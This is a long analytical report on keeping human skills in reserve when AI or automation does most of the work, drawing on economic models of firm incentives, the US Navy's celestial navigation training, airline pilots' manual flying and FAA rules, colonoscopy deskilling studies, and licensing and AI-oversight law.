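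Often the company would bear only part of that damage. If it bears 30%, and its customers and the public bear the rest, the reserve is worth only $1.2 million a year to the company. If the necessary practice costs $3 million a year, a company that considers only its own losses won't pay for it, even though everyone together would be $1 million a year better off on average. It would pay if the law made it bear more than 75% of the damage.

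Competition can eliminate the reserve even when the company bears the whole loss from a failure. A rival that keeps no reserve saves $3 million a year and has an 82% chance of going ten years without a failure. Over that time, it could spend the $30 million it saves on lower prices. The company that kept the reserve may then lose its customers before the reserve pays off, even though it was a good investment.

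The calculation also assumes that the reserve works. If the staff are so out of practice that they could prevent only half the damage, the reserve is worth half as much.

### Why a firm may let skill decline

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models how a firm's choices build or erode this skill. In the model, an AI system outperforms a worker when it functions, but sometimes it fails and the worker does the task alone. The firm chooses the worker's engagement, meaning how much of the task goes through the worker while the AI is functioning. An employer can raise engagement by setting aside some cases for unaided work, or by having staff commit to a judgement before they see the AI's answer. Shell, for example, requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI on it.

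Engagement lowers output today, because the worker is worse at the task than the AI, but it builds skill for later. Suppose the AI completes 80% of tasks correctly when it functions, the worker completes 50% alone, and the AI fails 10% of the time. At the rates of learning and erosion in one of the paper's illustrations, full engagement raises the worker's skill to 51% in the next period, while no engagement lets it fall to 42%. Full engagement also lowers today's output by about 1.4 percentage points on average. The extra 9 points of skill matter only in the 10% of cases when the AI fails, so they add only about 0.9 points to later output. The firm therefore leaves the work to the AI and lets the skill decline. At these rates, the gain from engagement exceeds the loss only if the AI fails more than about 14% of the time.

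More reliable AI weakens the reserve because the firm has less use for a fallback and the worker gets less practice from real failures. In the same illustration, keeping the worker's skill steady takes 86% of full engagement when the AI fails 10% of the time, and 97% when it fails 2%. The worker must therefore stay more engaged to maintain a skill that is less likely to be needed. This assumes that workers learn partly from failures, which an employer with a good simulator can stage instead of waiting for them.

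Singh and colleagues then let workers move between two firms that pay the same wages. A worker who gained skill at one firm may be working for the other when the AI fails, so each firm expects only half the later profit from that skill, whichever firm built it. Singh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, if workers care little about how much skill a job builds, the firms engage them no more than a firm whose workers could not leave would, and often less. In a related argument in 1962, the economist Gary Becker expected workers to pay for portable training themselves by accepting lower wages while they learned.

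In one example, two identical firms settle into different roles. One engages its workers fully, while the other does nothing and later employs some of the people its rival trained. The second firm earns 7.73 per worker and the first earns 7.47. The example shows that free-riding is possible, but not how common it would be with a reliable system, because the AI is unusable 72% of the time in the first period and 48% in the second.

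Workers' ability to change jobs can also have the opposite effect. If workers strongly prefer jobs that build skill, and firms cannot compete on pay, a firm may attract staff by involving them in work the AI could do. It will tend to favour workers who are already nearly as good as the AI, because involving them reduces output only slightly and the skill they gain is worth more in the labour market. A firm whose workers cannot leave involves the least skilled most. Competition for staff could therefore keep the best people in practice while the others fall further behind.

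In this model, more capable AI has no effect on engagement when workers cannot leave, because their skill matters only when the AI is off. When they can leave, more capable AI raises engagement, because people learn more from working alongside a better system. The effect of reliability also becomes uncertain when workers can leave, and engagement may be highest when the AI fails fairly often.

The model leaves out catastrophic failures and competition for customers, both of which matter for insurance. A failure costs the firm only the difference between the AI's output and the worker's, so the 14% threshold would be absurd for an autopilot, whose failure can crash a plane. Because the firms compete for workers but not for customers, a firm that pays for engagement earns less today but doesn't risk losing its market to a cheaper rival.

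In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose that systems which divide work between AIs and people should give people some tasks as training, even when an AI could do them. Their framework already sorts tasks by how serious a failure would be and whether anyone could undo it. A system could use the same information to choose practice tasks on which a person's mistake would do little harm. But a firm would save money by switching this feature off, so the proposal needs either a rule requiring it or an employer that expects to bear the consequences of a failure itself.

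### Celestial navigation in the US Navy

The US Navy would lose its own ships and crews if its navigation failed, and it doesn't have to underbid a rival every year. Even so, it let celestial navigation, one of its oldest skills, lapse. Navigators use a sextant to measure the height of the sun, moon and stars above the horizon, then work out the ship's position from those measurements. According to *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Navy's training programme at civilian universities stopped teaching the subject in 2000, and the Naval Academy dropped it in 2006. The Maritime Executive dates the end of the academy's courses to 1998, so the academy may have cut the subject in stages.

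The reason for dropping it was GPS, the American satellite system that gives a ship its position. The Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that GPS was accurate to within feet by 1995, while a skilled navigator with a sextant might get within 1.5 miles. Sextant sales fell sharply, and most of the few thousand still sold each year went to yacht owners who wanted a backup.

The Navy later decided it wanted a backup too, and restored celestial navigation training for ship navigators in 2011, according to Yachting's *U.S. Navy celestial navigation*. It also planned to extend the training to enlisted sailors. The Naval Academy resumed teaching the subject in the summer of 2015 at the direction of the head of the Navy, and it also teaches students how an enemy might jam electronic navigation. Arneson lists ageing systems, electrical faults and broken satellites as possible causes of a failure, and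 writes that cyberattacks, which press reports stressed, are not the most likely one. Michigan Public (2016) reports that at least one Navy ship had run aground in the previous decade partly because of problems with electronic navigation.

The new instruction took up three hours of a navigation course that students take in their third year. It covered principles and theory, with homework and tests. Ocean Navigator pointed out that the syllabus left out the core work of taking sights with a sextant. KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* quoted a navigation teacher at the academy as saying "we're just baby-stepping it" and reported that students would not become skilled with the sextant.

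Three hours of instruction is a very small commitment, and it gives little protection. An officer who has learned the theory would know what the tables and the sextant are for, and could probably relearn the method faster than a beginner. That might be enough on a long ocean crossing with clear skies and several days to practise, but not if the officer has to fix the ship's position on the first night after a failure.

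Some students get more practice. Nearly 600 a year spend part of the summer on training vessels, where they see what a day of navigation involves. The academy's offshore sailing team has raced from Massachusetts to Bermuda using GPS for only the first 50 miles. A ship needs only one or two people who can do the job well, so the training of ship navigators since 2011 may matter more than a short lesson for every future officer.

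The Navy required celestial navigation in its manual of core competencies for officers so that teaching it would not depend on one admiral's enthusiasm. Arneson describes a requirement that every officer learn the skill, but not one that someone on each ship stay good at it. Because the skill fades, a yearly test at sea would be more useful than a single exam at age 20.

Interference with GPS has become common since 2015. In June 2017, at least 20 ships in the Black Sea received false signals that placed them at an airport. In May 2025, the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea, and analysts suspected false signals. These incidents are a poor test of the Navy's training because they involved merchant ships near a coast. A position taken from the stars might be wrong by 1.5 miles, which makes it of little use there, and a crew would do better with radar and landmarks. The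 stars are most useful in mid-ocean, where there is less interference. If a warship lost GPS and its officers had to use a sextant, outsiders might not hear about it.

The Naval Academy could rebuild its course partly because another school still taught the subject. The Maritime Executive reports that the US Merchant Marine Academy had taught celestial navigation continuously and helped the Navy restart. The merchant academy had reason to continue because an international convention on seafarers' training requires deck officers on ocean-going merchant ships to learn celestial navigation. The Navy sets its own standards, so no outside rule prevented it from dropping the subject.

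### What airline pilots forget

Airline pilots provide a better test of skills kept in reserve, because researchers have measured how well they fly without automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator. The pilots flew with different amounts of help from the autopilot and from the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer.

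The pilots had mostly kept their ability to control the aircraft, though only 2 of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. On the approach to the airport, they drifted off course little more often without these aids than with them. While arriving in the area, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed 8% of the time on autopilot, 23% when they steered by hand with the flight director, and 15% when they used neither. These differences could have been due to chance.

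The pilots had much more trouble when they had to keep track of the flight themselves. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which stores the route and shows the aircraft's position on a map, and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons. They also disabled the warnings that identify instrument faults, then made instruments fail.

| Task | Result among 16 pilots |
|---|---|
| Fly to a radio beacon | 1 had difficulty |
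| Set the course for the final approach | 4 failed |
| Recognise the point for abandoning the landing | 7 missed it by two miles or more |
| Fly the correct heading after abandoning the landing | 6 failed |
| Hold altitude when their altimeter was wrong | 12 strayed by more than 300 feet |
| Keep clear of a stall when all airspeed readings were wrong | 15 triggered the stall warning |

Only one pilot completed the navigation exercise without any of the errors the researchers counted. Most could still operate the old equipment, but they made their worst mistakes when they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. When an altimeter was faulty, all 16 pilots said aloud that something was wrong, but five did not look at the other altimeters on board, and all five left their assigned altitude.

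Attention seems to explain part of this. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation between pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow what the computer is doing may keep their skills, while those who "set it and forget it" lose them. Weaker navigation skills could also have caused the mind-wandering, if those pilots found it harder to follow the flight.

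The study tested only 16 pilots, once each. All of them remembered thorough training in radio navigation, but nobody had measured their skill at the time, so the experiment can't show exactly how much they had lost. The copilot worked for the researchers and was not allowed to point out mistakes, some of which a real crew would probably have caught.

An earlier experiment supports the same division of skills. In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without practice. The trainees had kept their well-learned control of the aircraft, but their memory for procedures had deteriorated significantly. US rules reflect this difference. According to Casner and colleagues, a pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone by sight, but must stop flying on instruments after six months of inactivity.

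This affects what kind of practice is worthwhile. A pilot who turns off the autopilot but follows the flight director and the map mostly practices the skill that would have lasted anyway. Practice with failures doesn't necessarily help either. Pilots who said they sometimes rehearsed puzzling instrument readings at their airline did no better in the experiment, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few failures each time.

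### What the regulator recommends and what it requires

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, has encouraged hand flying since January 2013, when its *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) warned of an increase in handling errors and asked airlines to let pilots fly by hand during periods of low workload. This was a safety alert, which airlines "may take action on" voluntarily, according to the FAA's *Announcement of Safety Alert for Operators (SAFO) Web Site* (2006). A rule published in November 2013, by contrast, requires airlines to train pilots in specified manoeuvres.

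| FAA document | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Safety alert, January 2013 | Chances to fly by hand, in normal flights and in training | Recommendation |
| Training rule, November 2013 | Hand-flown departures and arrivals, slow flight, false airspeed readings, and recovery from stalls, upsets and bounced landings | Required, with compliance due by 2019 |
| Safety alert, May 2017 | Hand flying of whole departures and arrivals from time to time | Recommendation |
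| Advisory circular, November 2022 | A written policy on hand flying, and surprise exercises in the simulator | Recommendation, alongside a list of the required manoeuvres |

The required manoeuvres cover the situation in which 15 of Casner's 16 pilots triggered a stall warning, so an airline can't skip that exercise to save money. But the airline and the captain still decide how often pilots fly by hand with passengers on board, beyond what the aircraft and the procedure demand.

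The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours of hand flying a month, unless they have scientific evidence for the number. Park and colleagues, by contrast, simulated a fixed 20% share of unaided work. The FAA wants captains to judge from the weather, the traffic and the crew's fatigue when it is safe to practise. That is sensible for any single flight, but it makes total practice hard to monitor and allows a captain who never judges the conditions suitable to go without practising.

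*Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA did not know how often pilots flew by hand. Senior officials estimated that automation was in use 90% of the time, but no industry-wide data could confirm this. Of the nine randomly chosen airlines the auditors visited, only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. None of the initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots should spend on manual flying.

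Two of the nine airlines discouraged hand flying in normal conditions more than a year after the FAA began encouraging it. One told pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. Its senior managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments, so the airline could claim to follow the FAA's advice while its pilots got almost no practice.

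Testing had a similar weakness. A pilot who examined others on the FAA's behalf told the auditors that most candidates "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can", to reduce the risk of an error. The audit also cites a 2010 study of 30 experienced pilots who flew with only basic instruments. The FAA's standard required a score of 4 out of 5, but they averaged between 2.4 and 3.2 depending on the manoeuvre. About 80% had said that they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. People's own impressions of their skill are therefore a poor guide to whether they have kept it.

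The inspector general asked the FAA to set standards for deciding whether pilots get enough practice. The FAA agreed but said its new training rule already dealt with the problem. The auditors were not satisfied, because the FAA had not explained how it knew the required exercises were enough.

The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) partly answers them. It says that the required exercises are familiar and repetitive, so they may not show a pilot's true skill. It recommends adding unexpected ones, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without the flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from controllers. It also gives thinking skills as much attention as handling, in line with Casner's results. The FAA lists the circular as active, but the circular states that its contents "do not have the force and effect of law".

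Meanwhile, pilots may lose one of their remaining chances to practise hand flying. According to the circular, they usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing. *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System* (Daleo, 2026) reports on what its maker bills as the first automated take-off system for commercial passenger jets. The conditions the FAA proposed in October concern how much runway the aircraft needs. If such systems become common, airlines will have to use simulators to provide some of the practice that pilots now get on every flight.

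### A cost that every airline pays

Simulator practice costs money, and a rule requiring it of every airline lets them pass that cost on to passengers. Suppose an airline carries 10 million passengers a year and makes a profit of $5 on each. Extra training would cost $10 million, or $1 per passenger. If only this airline provides it, the airline can't raise its fares without losing passengers to its rivals, so its profit falls to about $4 per passenger. If every airline has to provide the training, they can all raise fares by about $1, and each still makes close to $5 per passenger.

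The airline in this example might even support the rule, as the hockey players supported compulsory helmets. Passengers end up paying for the training. An airline that trained its pilots better on its own would struggle to charge extra for it, because passengers choosing a ticket can see the fare and departure time but not how well the pilots are trained.

Airlines have their own reasons to keep pilots competent. A crash can ruin an airline. U.S. airlines also usually pay pilots by seniority, so an experienced captain who moves to another airline starts again at the bottom. An airline therefore keeps more of the benefit of its training than the firms in Singh and colleagues' model do. That may be why some airlines encouraged hand flying even without a rule requiring it, though others discouraged it.

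Practising hand flying on ordinary flights is cheaper than using a simulator, but the pilot is slightly more likely to stray from the assigned speed. In return, the pilot will be better prepared if an emergency comes. An airline that judges its pilots by small deviations will push them to use the autopilot. Requiring more hand flying with passengers on board could also cause accidents, so the FAA had good reason to make simulator exercises compulsory and leave hand flying on ordinary flights to judgement.

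The training rule lets airlines keep the advantages of automation on nearly every flight and adds only the cost of separate practice. This makes a compulsory reserve of skills much easier to defend against competition than a limit on AI use.

### When the machine rarely fails

One objection is that reserves will lose their value as AI improves. If the yearly chance of failure in the first example falls from 2% to 0.2%, the reserve is worth $400,000 a year instead of $4 million. At some point even a company that bears the whole loss should stop paying for it. Few people, for example, would want every driver to practise with a paper map in case GPS fails.

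However, the loss from a failure may grow as failure becomes less likely. A company that trusts its AI system more will use it for more things and employ fewer people who could take over. If the avoidable loss rises from $200 million to $2 billion while the chance of failure falls to 0.2%, the reserve is still worth $4 million.

A fall in the chance of failure is also hard to detect. A company with a 2% yearly chance will probably see no failure in ten years, and so will one with a 0.2% chance. Ruling out a 2% chance with 95% confidence would take about 150 years without a failure, or ten years at each of 15 similar companies whose systems fail independently. AI developers replace their models much more often than once a decade, so much of the record would come from systems no longer in use.

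The other part of the objection is that some tasks will become too fast or too large for people to take over. This has already happened in parts of aviation. Some military jets are so unstable that no pilot can fly them without computers, so practising would be pointless. Designers guard against computer failure in these aircraft by installing several computers that check each other.

A second AI system could also serve as a reserve, and its skills would not fade between emergencies. But it would help only if the two systems didn't fail together. In Casner's last exercise, the pilots could not find the true airspeed by comparing instruments, because all the instruments relied on the same blocked sensors. Two AI systems might share a supplier, a power source or a flaw in their training data. People would be a more independent backup, unless they had learned everything they knew about the task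 from the AI.

People can also be useful in an emergency without performing as well as the machine. A navigator whose position is wrong by 1.5 miles can still cross an ocean, and a pilot without a computer has to land safely but doesn't have to save fuel. If an AI system fails, staff who can handle only a tenth of its cases may still be able to pick out the urgent ones and postpone the rest. Employers should therefore decide which services have to continue during a failure and train people to provide them. Similarly, in Singh and colleagues' model, a firm with no other reason to build a worker's skill stops once the worker is a good enough fallback.

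For the same reason, the insurance argument justifies preserving much less skill than Russell hopes to. A ship needs only one or two people who can navigate by the stars, and an airline needs only its pilots to be able to fly by hand. Where a failure would do little harm, or a second machine could take over, insurance is no reason to keep anyone in practice.

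## Professional licensing: colonoscopy, law and psychotherapy

American airlines put their pilots through the required simulator exercises because the regulator can ground pilots who skip them. Doctors, lawyers and therapists also need a license to work, so their professions could require unaided skill to keep it. Colonoscopy is the best field for examining this idea because researchers have measured how well doctors who are used to AI perform without it.

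### Four clinics in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Detection software marks anything on the screen that looks like a growth.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that installed such software in late 2021. The clinics were taking part in a trial in which the software turned on or off automatically depending on the date, so endoscopists worked without it on some days. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software was installed with those from the three months after.

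The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average. They found adenomas in 28.4% of unaided examinations (226 of 795) before the software was introduced and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

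Poland also suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists, performing 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Endoscopists tend to find less when they hurry, and the time they spent looking was not recorded. The clinic with the highest initial detection rate had the largest fall, 12.1 percentage points, as expected if that initial rate was partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas (the most dangerous kind) found per examination did not change.

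The results with the software on are also puzzling, because the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. If they had lost only the ability to work unaided, the software should have kept their rate at least as high as before. Perhaps they searched less carefully whether the software was on or off, or perhaps the patients who came in early 2022 had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and two co-authors later described the study as hypothesis-generating.

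### Whether the skill comes back

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The Norwegian registry counts examinations that find a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the rates in the table can be compared within each row but not between the two countries.

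| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Unaided, after exposure to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after giving up the software. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, but a fall as steep as the Polish one is unlikely. These endoscopists got no measurable help from the software. If they mostly ignored it, they had little chance to become dependent on it. The less experienced group seems to have kept some of its gain, but almost none of it remained once the researchers accounted for which endoscopists did the examinations. Three of the seven endoscopists, all of whom had started below the group's average, performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase,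 which raised the group's rate.

The two studies also tested different things, because the Norwegians had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish endoscopists were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary and disappear once the software is gone. That would make it more a lapse of attention than a loss of skill, like the mind-wandering among Casner's pilots. This is also more plausible than people with 28 years of experience forgetting in three months how to recognise an adenoma. A lapse of attention still matters if the software fails one morning, because endoscopists who normally use it would then be in the position of the Polish group.

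The best evidence against deskilling comes from Japan. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a centre that had detection software in half of its examination units for three years. Adenoma detection in the other units did not decline. The doctors' three more years of experience could have hidden a loss of skill, but they mixed aided and unaided work much as the doctors in the Polish study did, and for much longer. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

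About half of the examinations in both Poland and Japan were still unaided, so neither study shows what happens to endoscopists who never switch the software off. This also undermines one of the estimates in Park and colleagues' model of skill loss. They fitted a forgetting rate of 2% a week to the Polish result. That rate produces a 21% loss over 12 weeks only if the endoscopists did no unaided work, but they did 47% of their examinations unaided.

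### How much the software helps

Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, but they suspect that such trials exaggerate the benefit. After the Polish clinics introduced AI, their detection rate was 25.3% with it and 22.4% without it, a difference of almost 3 points, but both rates were below the 28.4% recorded before AI was introduced. If using AI makes endoscopists worse when they work without it, part of the measured benefit comes from the lower detection rate in the comparison group.

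A large American study avoids this problem. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 Veterans Health Administration (VA) hospitals and clinics that received the software with 97 that did not. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the sites with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The control group had no devices to become dependent on, so the relative gain of about 5 points is probably real. The best endoscopists improved about as much as the weakest.

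Using AI does not always give an advantage, though. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a German randomised trial, found no benefit for highly experienced endoscopists.

The VA decided, because of its own results, to buy AI colonoscopy devices for all its facilities, which perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. In a survey of 124 endoscopists, a quarter worried about relying on the devices too much. Dominitz and colleagues write that the effect on skill "remains undetermined". Once every facility has the software, the VA can determine that effect only by switching the software off for some examinations.

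### How a licence changes the game

A licensing system can preserve skill at several points in a career. An entry examination stops people from practising before they are competent, and a required minimum number of cases makes them gain experience first. Recertification checks whether they still have the skill years later. Quality benchmarks identify those whose results are poor, and the licensing body's power to exclude people gives everyone a reason to take the other requirements seriously.

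Exclusion is a much stronger penalty than a modest fine. In the two-firm game, a firm could pay a fine of 3 and still finish ahead of its rival. A firm that loses its licence for a year earns nothing, and its clients go to the rival that held back. Inspectors don't need to catch every firm that delegates. When both firms delegate, each earns 8, against 6 for holding back, so delegating earns less on average than holding back if the risk of losing the whole 8 is more than one in four. If the ban lasts several years, less frequent inspections are enough.

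Licensing also weakens the premise that competitors can't agree to limit how much they delegate to AI. Members of a licensed profession already answer to a body that can expel them, and newcomers can't undercut them without accepting the same rules.

Entry requirements matter because some trainees may never acquire a skill that their teachers are at risk of losing. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, distinguish this "never-skilling" from deskilling and from mis-skilling, which is learning a flawed method that looks like competence. They cite a survey in which 85.5% of medical trainees used AI tools for clinical decisions, writing or research, while 97.1% had received no formal teaching about AI. An unaided examination before qualification would detect never-skilling, but it would not show whether an endoscopist who passed it 20 years ago has since lost the skill.

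Quality benchmarks can encourage endoscopists to depend on AI. Of the VA endoscopists who started below a 40% detection rate, 55% reached that level at facilities with the software, compared with 20% at the others. A hospital that enforces the benchmark without asking how endoscopists met it gives the weaker ones a strong reason to use AI all the time. Patients may well benefit, but the benchmark then no longer measures what the endoscopist can do alone.

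### What endoscopists have to do now

American state boards license doctors to practise medicine in general, and hospitals decide which of them may perform colonoscopies. The American Board of Internal Medicine certifies gastroenterologists with multiple-choice questions, so a doctor can stay certified without showing anyone an unaided colonoscopy.

The most detailed guidance on AI comes from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, sets out six statements that at least 90% of the society's panel accepted. Endoscopists should have basic competence before they use AI, and their training should teach them not to rely on it exclusively. Clinics should monitor measures such as the detection rate before, during and after the introduction of AI. They add that a clinic might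 need a "washout" period without AI to see what its endoscopists can do, and might consider withdrawing the software if it has unwanted effects.

None of the six statements sets a number of unaided cases or a minimum unaided detection rate. The authors also make no recommendation on whether trainees should learn with AI from the start, because they found too little evidence. The society's disclaimer says its position statements "are not rules" and do not establish a legal standard of care.

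In December 2025, the World Endoscopy Organization published a consensus by 14 experts from 11 countries, which covers data governance, liability and bias, according to a summary by ACP (2025). The American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy opened draft guidance on detection software for public comment until July 2026, and its announcement says the guidance is about the software's effect on detection (ASGE, 2026). Endoscopists therefore have plenty of advice about AI, but these documents contain no binding rule that would keep them practised at working without it.

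### What a binding rule would need

The Polish trial shows how a clinic could enforce unaided practice. Its software switched off automatically on certain dates, so endoscopists could not choose to work unaided only on easy patients. A regulator could require the same arrangement and inspect the device's records. That would be much easier than policing a lawyer's use of a chatbot at home.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study it discusses, propose scheduled practice with the AI off and separate audits of results with and without it. They don't think hospitals should try to preserve every skill. An endoscopist who spends less effort spotting growths may spend more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to remove. They call this skill reallocation,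 and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that people need when the AI is absent or wrong.

Unaided ability is hard to measure. Suppose an endoscopist performs 300 colonoscopies a year, 60 of them unaided, and finds adenomas in 30% of patients. Chance alone could move one year's unaided result by 12 points in either direction. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 24%, an auditor would need about 850 unaided examinations from before the fall and 850 from after it. At 60 a year, each set would take about 14 years to collect.

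A rule would therefore have to be based on the performance of whole clinics, or on tests in which individuals all look for the same growths in recorded examinations. These tests can be much harder than an average day's work and put no patient at risk. They don't measure how well an endoscopist handles the camera, but the software doesn't do that part of the job.

The penalty could start with retraining and supervised work, and end with the loss of permission to perform the procedure. Like the fines in Ostrom's villages, this would let a regulator act on a poor result without immediately ending a career. The rule would also have to protect endoscopists who follow it, because if one missed a cancer on a compulsory unaided day, the patient's lawyer would ask why the software was off.

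### When declining AI becomes incompetence

A profession's power to expel members for relying on AI also allows it to expel them for refusing to use it. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, on lawyers' use of generative AI, says that lawyers need a reasonable understanding of the tools they use and must check the output to a degree that suits the task. It does not require lawyers to use AI tools, but says "it is conceivable that lawyers will eventually have to use them" to do certain tasks competently.

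The opinion is only advice, and only the states can discipline lawyers. However, most states have adopted the association's comment that a competent lawyer should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. A lawyer who spends ten hours on research that a colleague could finish in one may also have trouble justifying the bill, since lawyers may charge only reasonable fees.

So far, courts have mostly punished lawyers for trusting AI too much. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for filing a brief full of quotations that AI had invented. It declined to make that lawyer pay the other side's costs, partly because the opposing lawyers had not noticed the fabrications. Decisions like this give lawyers a strong reason to check sources, but a lawyer could check every quotation in an AI-written brief by searching a database and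 still lose the ability to construct such arguments.

Courts can also find that a whole trade has been too slow to adopt a technology. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

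Doctors have more protection, because courts usually compare them with other competent doctors. An endoscopist who works without AI is fairly safe from lawsuits while many colleagues do the same, but becomes easier to sue as more of them adopt it. Professional guidelines can speed this up. According to the limbic's *First global consensus sets rules for AI in endoscopy*, the World Endoscopy Organization's panel warned that endorsing an AI system in a guideline can "effectively redefine the legal standard of care".

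Guidelines do not yet agree on whether endoscopists should routinely use detection software. Olabintan, Fearnley and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial intelligence in endoscopy* that a panel convened by the British Medical Journal weakly recommended against routine use, the European society weakly recommended it, and the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation. While the guidelines disagree, a patient who sued over an unaided examination would have difficulty proving negligence. Results like the VA's could change this, and endoscopists would then need a licensing rule that expressly allowed them to practise without the software.

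### Keeping a person in the role

Some laws reserve work for people without testing how well those people could do it without AI. In August 2025 Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which bars anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing, but not to make therapeutic decisions, detect a client's emotions or conduct therapeutic conversations. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation.

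The ban on AI conversations probably preserves therapists' skill, although the law doesn't test for it. A therapist who has to conduct every session gets several hours of practice a day. The law does less to preserve skill in writing treatment plans, which AI may draft if a licensed professional reviews and approves them. A therapist who only approves drafts could lose the ability to write a plan, like the officer who only approves target lists. The screenwriters' contract leaves a similar gap.

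More broadly, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the higher limit applies to large companies.

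These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The later date would normally apply to detection software for colonoscopy.

A regulator could interpret "competence" as the ability to do the task unaided, but the Act doesn't specify this. A hospital could argue that an endoscopist who has completed a course on the software's limits is competent to oversee it. To preserve skill, the regulator would have to specify an unaided test and repeat it, since an earlier result may no longer hold.

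### Patients who would have benefited from AI

The most serious objection to unaided practice is that it harms patients. Suppose the VA did a fifth of its 240,000 yearly colonoscopies without the software, and the software finds adenomas in an extra 5% of patients. Endoscopists would then miss adenomas in about 2,400 patients a year that the software would have found. Most of these adenomas would be small, and many would never become cancer.

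Estimates of how many more cancers would follow from unaided colonoscopies are very uncertain. In an American comparison reported by the HMP Global Learning Network, 0.21% of patients examined before AI came into use developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after their colonoscopy, compared with 0.11% of those examined afterwards. If AI caused the whole difference, 48,000 unaided examinations would lead to 48 more cancers. But other parts of the examination may also have improved between the two periods. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

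This much practice on patients would do more harm than good if its only purpose were to prepare endoscopists for software failures. Suppose it prevents a 6-point fall in unaided detection, as large as the Polish one, and the software is out of action for 1% of examinations. The practice would then help endoscopists find adenomas in about 144 more patients a year but cause them to miss adenomas in 2,400. The two numbers would be equal only if the software were unavailable for about one examination in six.

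Unaided practice may also make endoscopists better at working with AI, for example by keeping them alert to growths that the software misses. If so, raising detection in the other 192,000 examinations by just 1.25 points would offset the growths missed during unaided practice. The low Polish rate with AI switched on is a hint of such an effect, but testing for it would take a trial comparing endoscopists who practise unaided with others who never do.

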